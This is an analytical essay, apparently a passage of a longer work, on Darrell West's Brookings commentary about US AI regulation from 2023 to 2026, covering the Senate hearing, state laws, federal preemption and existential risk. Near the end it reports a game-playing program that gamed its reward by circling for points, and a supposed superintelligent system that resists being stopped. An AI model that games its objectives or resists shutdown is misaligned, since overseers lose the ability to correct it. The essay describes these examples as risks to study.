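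Two days after the 2024 election, West gave his own assessment in Brookings' *How disinformation defined the 2024 election narrative* (2024). He blamed false stories in general and treated AI as one of several tools for making them. His examples included claims that immigrants were eating pets and that hurricane relief money was going to undocumented immigrants. The security researcher Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI hadn't driven the pet story or the false claims about hurricane relief. West also cited polling that showed voters held mistaken views about crime and the economy, but it doesn't show where they got those views.

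### The Senate hearing with Sam Altman

On May 16, 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus of New York University. West's Brookings commentary the next day, *Senate hearing highlights AI harms and need for tougher regulation* (2023), lists seven recommendations, most of them other people's.

By West's account, Altman and others thought companies should tell consumers when AI had produced a video or recording. Marcus suggested labels like the nutrition labels on food. Montgomery argued for tighter rules on riskier uses and described IBM's internal review board, which resembles the boards West had proposed in 2018. Several senators favored licenses for high-risk AI, provided the licenses didn't restrict open-source models or small businesses. Senator Marsha Blackburn wanted creators paid when companies train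 AI on their work, and mentioned an AI song that sounded like Garth Brooks.

West himself argued that large language models "should be tested through third parties and results made available to ...". In 2020 he had said only that organizations "should consider" audits, and he hadn't insisted on publication. Published results would let a school or hospital compare products before buying one. But he didn't say who would choose the auditors, what they would test for, or what would happen to a model that did badly.

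West was more tentative about a regulator, writing that "it may be time" for a new agency with the expertise to "monitor, assess, and regulate AI".

West begins the passage on risk by reporting Montgomery's argument and ends it by writing, without attribution, that dangerous applications "warrant more detailed scrutiny", so it is harder to tell whose view this is. He probably agreed with her, since he had praised the EU's risk-based approach in 2021. He did not endorse licensing in a comparable way.

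### The case for one agency, and against it

West argued for a central AI regulator because AI reaches into nearly every sector. Without one, he said, finance, health, transportation, education, housing and employment would each get different AI rules. He called this a "Tower of Babel" that would be "disjointed, disorganized, and ineffective".

But in 2020 West had wanted general laws only for problems that span industries, such as privacy, and sector-specific rules for the rest. In his 2022 paper, he divided agencies' codes of conduct the same way.

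The two positions are compatible if the new agency writes only the rules common to all sectors. It could set one method for auditing bias, for example, while the health department still decided how accurate a hospital's software must be. West didn't describe that arrangement. He presented different rules for different sectors as the failure that a new agency would prevent, and on that reading the 2023 article contradicts his earlier writing. His historical examples don't reconcile the two positions either. He cited the federal regulators of car safety and broadcasting, but each oversees a fairly distinct industry, and he argued that AI is not a distinct industry.

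A few weeks later, Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organization, made the strongest argument for the other side in *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*. He quoted West on the bipartisan mood at the hearing but drew a different conclusion from it. He argued against the EU's cross-sector law, not a single American agency, though most of his reasoning applies to both.

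Frank argued that laws on children's privacy, securities and aviation still apply when an algorithm is involved, so the agencies that enforce them should write the AI rules for their own fields. They could also act sooner. The Federal Election Commission, for example, could issue an opinion requiring campaigns to disclose AI content in their ads. Courts would settle cases that didn't clearly belong to one agency. He also feared that heavy regulation would protect today's leading companies from newcomers. This is a serious worry about any regulator whose rules OpenAI could afford to follow but a start-up could not.

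West's article came out before Frank's, and its Babel warning comes closest to answering Frank's argument. The warning has some force, because a bank and a landlord might use similar software to screen applicants, and two agencies could easily give them conflicting instructions. On protecting newcomers, West only reported the senators' condition about small businesses.

One fact Frank cited supports West's argument more than any of this. A 2019 executive order required federal agencies to draw up plans for regulating AI, and by December 2022 only 5 of the 41 major agencies had done so. Frank wanted Congress to set deadlines and pay for more experts. But if experts are scarce, there is a decent case for putting them in one place for several departments to share. A new agency would still have to recruit them at government salaries, and West had no plan for that.

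### California and the Senate roadmap

West's next idea was to influence companies through government purchasing, which didn't need a regulator. On September 6, 2023, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to study the risks of generative AI and rethink how they buy it. In Brookings' *California charts the future of AI* (2023), West argued that the state's purchasing standards would probably become national or even global ones, because companies can't build 50 versions of a product for 50 states.

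He overstated the state's leverage. He cited its $310.8 billion budget as purchasing power, but much of a state budget goes to schools, health coverage and salaries. A company that sells only to consumers could ignore the purchasing rules, and one that sells to the state could offer it a special version, as software companies often do for large customers.

West also predicted that the order would do more than produce reports that "gather dust on a shelf", and that California's legislators might act where Congress was stuck. He was right that states would play a larger role. Kohler (2025), in *Technology Federalism*, described them as "regulators of first resort" on AI where Congress had been slow, although that doesn't show that purchasing rules gave them this role. Some critics thought California already had too much influence. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Is California Poised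 to Exert Too Much Influence on AI?* reports Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer's objection that a few California bills could shape AI policy for the whole country. West had welcomed that prospect, perhaps because one dominant state would at least spare companies 50 different sets of rules.

Congress had passed no law on AI risks by June 2024, according to Brookings' *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation?* (2024). That year, West and Turner Lee discussed the AI roadmap from Senator Chuck Schumer's bipartisan group in TechTank's *What to make of the new AI Roadmap*. They described the episode as a look at the plan's opportunities and challenges.

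## Deregulation, public backlash and existential risk, 2025 and 2026

Schumer's roadmap didn't lead to a general AI law, and by the spring of 2025 Washington was removing rules. President Trump had repealed Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which put guardrails on federal agencies' use of the technology, and Congress was considering a ten-year halt to enforcing state AI laws. In *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation*, published by Brookings on May 27, 2025, West argued that public anger could reverse many of the industry's gains.

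### How West expected the backlash to work

West's account starts with the technology industry's access to government. Executives had accompanied Trump to the Middle East and won multibillion-dollar contracts, and leading industry figures held government posts overseeing AI, cryptocurrency and space. The industry also faced fewer rules. West expected harms to accumulate and become public, reducing people's trust in the technology. He argued that distrust slows adoption and leads voters to demand oversight, and that politicians who dismiss these concerns risk their credibility, so they eventually regulate.

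He took part of this from Tom Wheeler, a Brookings colleague who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under Barack Obama. Wheeler's 2023 book *Techlash* predicted that rapid invention and concentrated wealth would bring demands for regulation, as they had a century earlier. West added that cars, television and the internet had gone through the same cycle.

Public alarm about a technology can evidently last a generation without producing the federal law people want. Americans have worried about online privacy for decades, yet Turner Lee and West (2026) were still calling for a national privacy law in *Tech outlooks for 2026*, a February podcast.

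West's main evidence about the public was a 2025 Heartland survey in which 72 percent of American adults had concerns about AI. Their worries included privacy, cybersecurity, bias and a lack of transparency, and he wrote that Republicans and Democrats shared them. But someone who worries about AI may still oppose a new regulator, or may favor one and vote on other issues, such as grocery prices.

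West's list of harms is also uneven. He pointed to Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, which had gained access to sensitive government data and was deploying AI across federal agencies, and noted its unpopularity. But its budget cuts gave people other reasons to dislike it. He mentioned a hack in Rhode Island that may have exposed the health data of hundreds of thousands of residents, but didn't say AI was involved. His facial recognition example is stronger, because the technology is less accurate on non-white faces.

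West also claimed that hallucinations, or facts invented by an AI system, were becoming more common as the technology advanced. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), published about six weeks later, reports more mixed results. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 made up answers about 37 percent of the time, compared with nearly 60 percent for the older GPT-4o, but its newest reasoning systems did so more often than their predecessors.

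According to West, Sam Altman asked Congress for regulation in 2023, then reversed himself before a Senate committee in May 2025, saying that everything was fine and no regulation was needed. West quoted neither hearing. The claim of a complete reversal needs Altman's actual words as evidence, because an executive can oppose one kind of rule, such as a license before each release, and still accept others.

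### The forecast by December 2026

West set no date and didn't say how much regulation would count as a backlash, so his forecast is hard to disprove. Early evidence supported it. On July 1, 2025, five weeks after his article, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the moratorium on state AI laws. The lopsided vote also fits his view that worry about AI crosses party lines. A press release from that day, listed on the Center for Data Innovation's *Artificial Intelligence* page, complained that the country now had "no guardrails" against costly state laws, though West uses "guardrails" in the opposite sense.

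Polls also fit West's argument, which depends on distrust of the industry. About half of American adults told Pew in September 2025 that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Built In's *AI Is Shaping Up to Be America's Next Political Fault Line*. In a survey that Brookings analyzed, about three-quarters feared job losses. The most relevant results are from a Quinnipiac poll that Senator Bernie Sanders cited in an April 2026 op-ed, excerpted in Currier (2026). In that poll, 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good, and only 5 percent thought the people leading its development represented their interests. The 5 percent figure measures distrust of the industry far better than West's 72 percent did. These surveys ask different questions, however, so comparing them does not show that hostility is growing.

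State governments have done the most to confirm West's views. California's law on the largest AI developers took effect in January 2026, and New York's follows on January 1, 2027. Both require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois went further in July 2026, becoming the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits are close to the third-party testing West called for after the 2023 Senate hearing, though the legislators may not have known of his proposal.

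These laws are weaker evidence for the process West described. They deal mainly with safety failures in the most advanced models, while his list was mostly about privacy, bias and invented facts. California legislators were also working on such a law in 2024, before the events that he thought would set off the backlash.

Congress has done much less. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make large companies and federal agencies report every three months how many people they had hired, laid off or displaced because of AI. The Labor Department would publish the totals. West expected bipartisan bills of this kind, but this one would only collect information. The country still has no comprehensive federal AI law.

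Meanwhile, the White House has issued executive orders meant to create a "minimally burdensome" national framework and curb state environmental and safety laws, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*. West's cycle leaves out this federal reaction. Every new state law gives AI companies another reason to want a federal override, so a successful backlash in California or New York can strengthen the campaign for federal preemption.

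Shortly before the November midterms, West, Adler, Fiedler and colleagues contributed to *The midterm effect* (2026), a Brookings collection on what the election could mean for public policy. The polls show that voters were uneasy about AI, but they don't show that the issue changed many votes.

### Preemption and the states

In the February podcast, West said he was "personally worried about how Trump is trying to repeal federalism", the division of power between the national government and the states. He saw the order against state AI laws as part of a pattern that included sending the National Guard into cities and withholding grants from states that hadn't backed Trump.

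Gale and West (2025), in *The war over federalism*, had defended federalism in general terms five months earlier, without mentioning AI. They argued that it lets states try different policies and challenge the national government. They called Trump's moves "a dangerous usurpation of state and local rights" and found it odd that Republicans, the traditional party of states' rights, supported them. West's own view may also have changed, judging by his titles. *Brookings Reports by Darrell M. West* includes a September 2022 article called *Why Federalism Has Become Risky for American Democracy*.

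West read Trump's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, more calmly than Turner Lee, who stressed that states that resisted might lose federal money for broadband. He thought Trump had drafted it fairly narrowly to survive in court, and said it spared state rules on data center permits, land use and social media. This reading is generous, because the order's exceptions for child safety, data center infrastructure and state purchasing apply only to the bill that Trump's advisers were to draft for Congress. They don't limit the lawsuits and funding conditions that the order also sets up.

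West's main objection was that if Washington holds the states back for three or five years, AI tools will be "embedded in everything we do" and almost impossible to regulate. He suspected many technology companies would like that outcome. This argument is hard to reconcile with his May 2025 backlash article, which offered cars and television as proof that regulation eventually comes. Both were everywhere before governments wrote many of the rules that now govern them. He could fairly say that late rules cost more and leave more people hurt in the meantime, but that is a weaker claim than saying AI will be almost impossible to regulate.

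In 2020 West wanted uniform national rules for self-driving cars. That is consistent with opposing an order that blocks state rules without writing federal ones, because such an order gives companies uniformity but gives the public no protection.

With Congress stuck, West looked to New York City, where Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, was advising the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. West hoped Mamdani would use the city as a testing ground, and thought its rules might become a national standard in practice, much as he had said of California in 2023. His most concrete suggestion was that stores tell customers when they use facial recognition, with attention to how long they keep the images. The rule is sensible, but it won't spread the way he described, because a chain can post signs in its New York stores without changing anything in its stores elsewhere.

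A deeper problem with relying on one big state or city is that people elsewhere have no vote on its rules. Gale and West complained that states had begun imposing their preferences on one another, and a California or New York rule that companies apply everywhere does roughly that to Texans. West seems to object to this on abortion and redistricting but not on AI.

West wanted Congress to handle some subjects. After people used Grok, Musk's chatbot, to undress women in photographs, he said the country had no national law against it and needed one. He overlooked the Take It Down Act of 2025, which made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. The act targets people who publish the images and platforms that host them, so he still had a case for holding the makers of such tools responsible.

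Data centers are an exception to his interest in statewide and national rules. Brookings lists a January 2026 report by him and Turner Lee on why community benefit agreements are necessary. In these agreements, a developer promises a town benefits such as jobs or money in return for its support. A town can negotiate one regardless of what happens to state AI laws, but a poor town that badly wants the investment won't have much bargaining power.

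### Workers and "robot relations"

West returned to the subject of his 2018 book in *Ways to help workers suffering from AI-related job losses*, which Brookings published in July 2025. As in 2018, he recommended broader benefits, looser job licensing, more retraining and access to high-speed internet, but now with more urgency. He wrote that AI-related job losses were starting to accelerate, and the excerpt on Giving Compass cites a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs.

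There is still little evidence of actual job losses. GZERO Media reported that companies have slowed entry-level hiring and cited AI as the reason, but AI is also a convenient excuse for companies that are cutting back anyway. Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* notes that some people see little AI-related job loss so far. Better statistics would help, but Brookings' *How tech firms should address job concerns and skill development* (2026) says federal agencies lack public data on many parts of the digital economy. Hawley and Warner's bill would partly fill that gap.

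In *Organizations will need AI and robot relations departments*, West (2026) proposed an office to manage relations between people and machines, much as human resources manages relations among people. According to Allwork.Space's *Companies May Need AI And Robot Relations Departments, Brookings Says* (2026), the office would help employees adapt to AI agents and robots, handle complaints about biased software and help decide which tasks to automate. The summary also forecasts new jobs for people who manage AI agents, supervise robots or liaise between technical staff and everyone else.

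Suppose an insurer gives its claims staff an AI agent that drafts decisions. One employee thinks it rejects too many claims from older customers, and another now spends her whole day correcting it. Today the first complaint might go to the IT department and the second to human resources, and neither office could fix the problem alone. The new department would handle both complaints.

The office would also answer to the insurer. An employee who explains what the agent gets wrong may be showing the company what to fix before it replaces her, and the people she confides in help decide what to automate. The company ethicists and review boards that West recommended had a similar weakness. A union, or a legal right to be consulted, would protect her better than a sympathetic office within the company.

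The department also has little to offer her once she is laid off. For that, the article turns to public policy: lifelong learning, recognition of caregiving as work, shorter workweeks and basic income. Allwork.Space lists all of these as potential ideas. West still had not developed a definite plan for basic income.

### Existential risk

In September 2026, these questions were overshadowed by existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. It had become an ordinary subject for policy analysts. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments as part of a proposed slowdown in AI development. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) presents experts' assessments of the proposal. TheWrap reported that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and said that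 people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

West discussed existential risk twice that month. He hosted the TechTank episode *Weighing the existential risks of AI and the proposals to prevent them* (West, 2026), in which he discussed current AI safety proposals with Wheeler and Bill Galston, another Brookings colleague. Asking about a pause or a license as host does not amount to endorsing one. He also contributed to Brookings' *Is the AI existential threat real* (2026), a roundtable in which scholars from across the institution addressed the risks and what regulators should do about them.

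His earlier statements, such as his dismissal of Musk's warnings in 2020, focus mostly on nearer harms. In the February 2026 podcast, he and Turner Lee discussed the year's technology agenda, from preemption to phones in schools, without raising extinction or loss of control. He also wrote an article that year on consumer protection and dynamic pricing, listed on Brookings' *Artificial Intelligence* page. In a June podcast, *How technology can help save democracy*, West and Noveck (2026) discussed how AI might involve citizens more in government and improve public services.

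In February, while discussing phones in classrooms, West said that bans had hardly ever worked on a new technology because people find ways around them. That argument is weaker against an AI slowdown, because a few companies with enormous data centers are much easier to watch than several million teenagers.

The July 2025 Brookings article on existential risk, which isn't on West's list of publications, shares his old priorities but takes the danger more seriously. It accepts that a very capable system could do great harm if its developers specified its goals badly. It gives the small-scale example of a program that was trained to collect points in a racing game and learned to circle endlessly for them instead of finishing the race. A superintelligent system with a similar flaw might resist anyone who tried to stop it. The article still puts more urgent harms first because it considers such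 systems remote. It cites a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76 percent of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence, and it finds "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at a human technician's level.

The case for waiting depends on that last judgment, which was about the agents of mid-2025. Brookings counted on "plenty of time" to solve the problem of badly specified goals, but there would be much less time once agents could help build their own successors. Brookings is still debating whether worry about catastrophe crowds out attention to more immediate threats. Wright (2026) discussed this question with his colleagues Elham Tabassi and Kyle Chan in *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?*

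Wheeler has been the most definite about what to do. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler (2026) argued that AI companies must make their decisions with the public interest in mind. In October he objected, in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026), that a pact Trump had called "morally binding" let the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The third-party tests with public results that West demanded in 2023 would meet part of that objection, because companies couldn't hide bad results.

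By November the White House had a superintelligence task force dealing with the leading companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Safety and Governance* (2026). The administration, which began by repealing AI rules, had therefore moved some way toward supervising the industry, as West had forecast. Fear of catastrophe seems to have influenced it more than the privacy breaches and biased software on his list.
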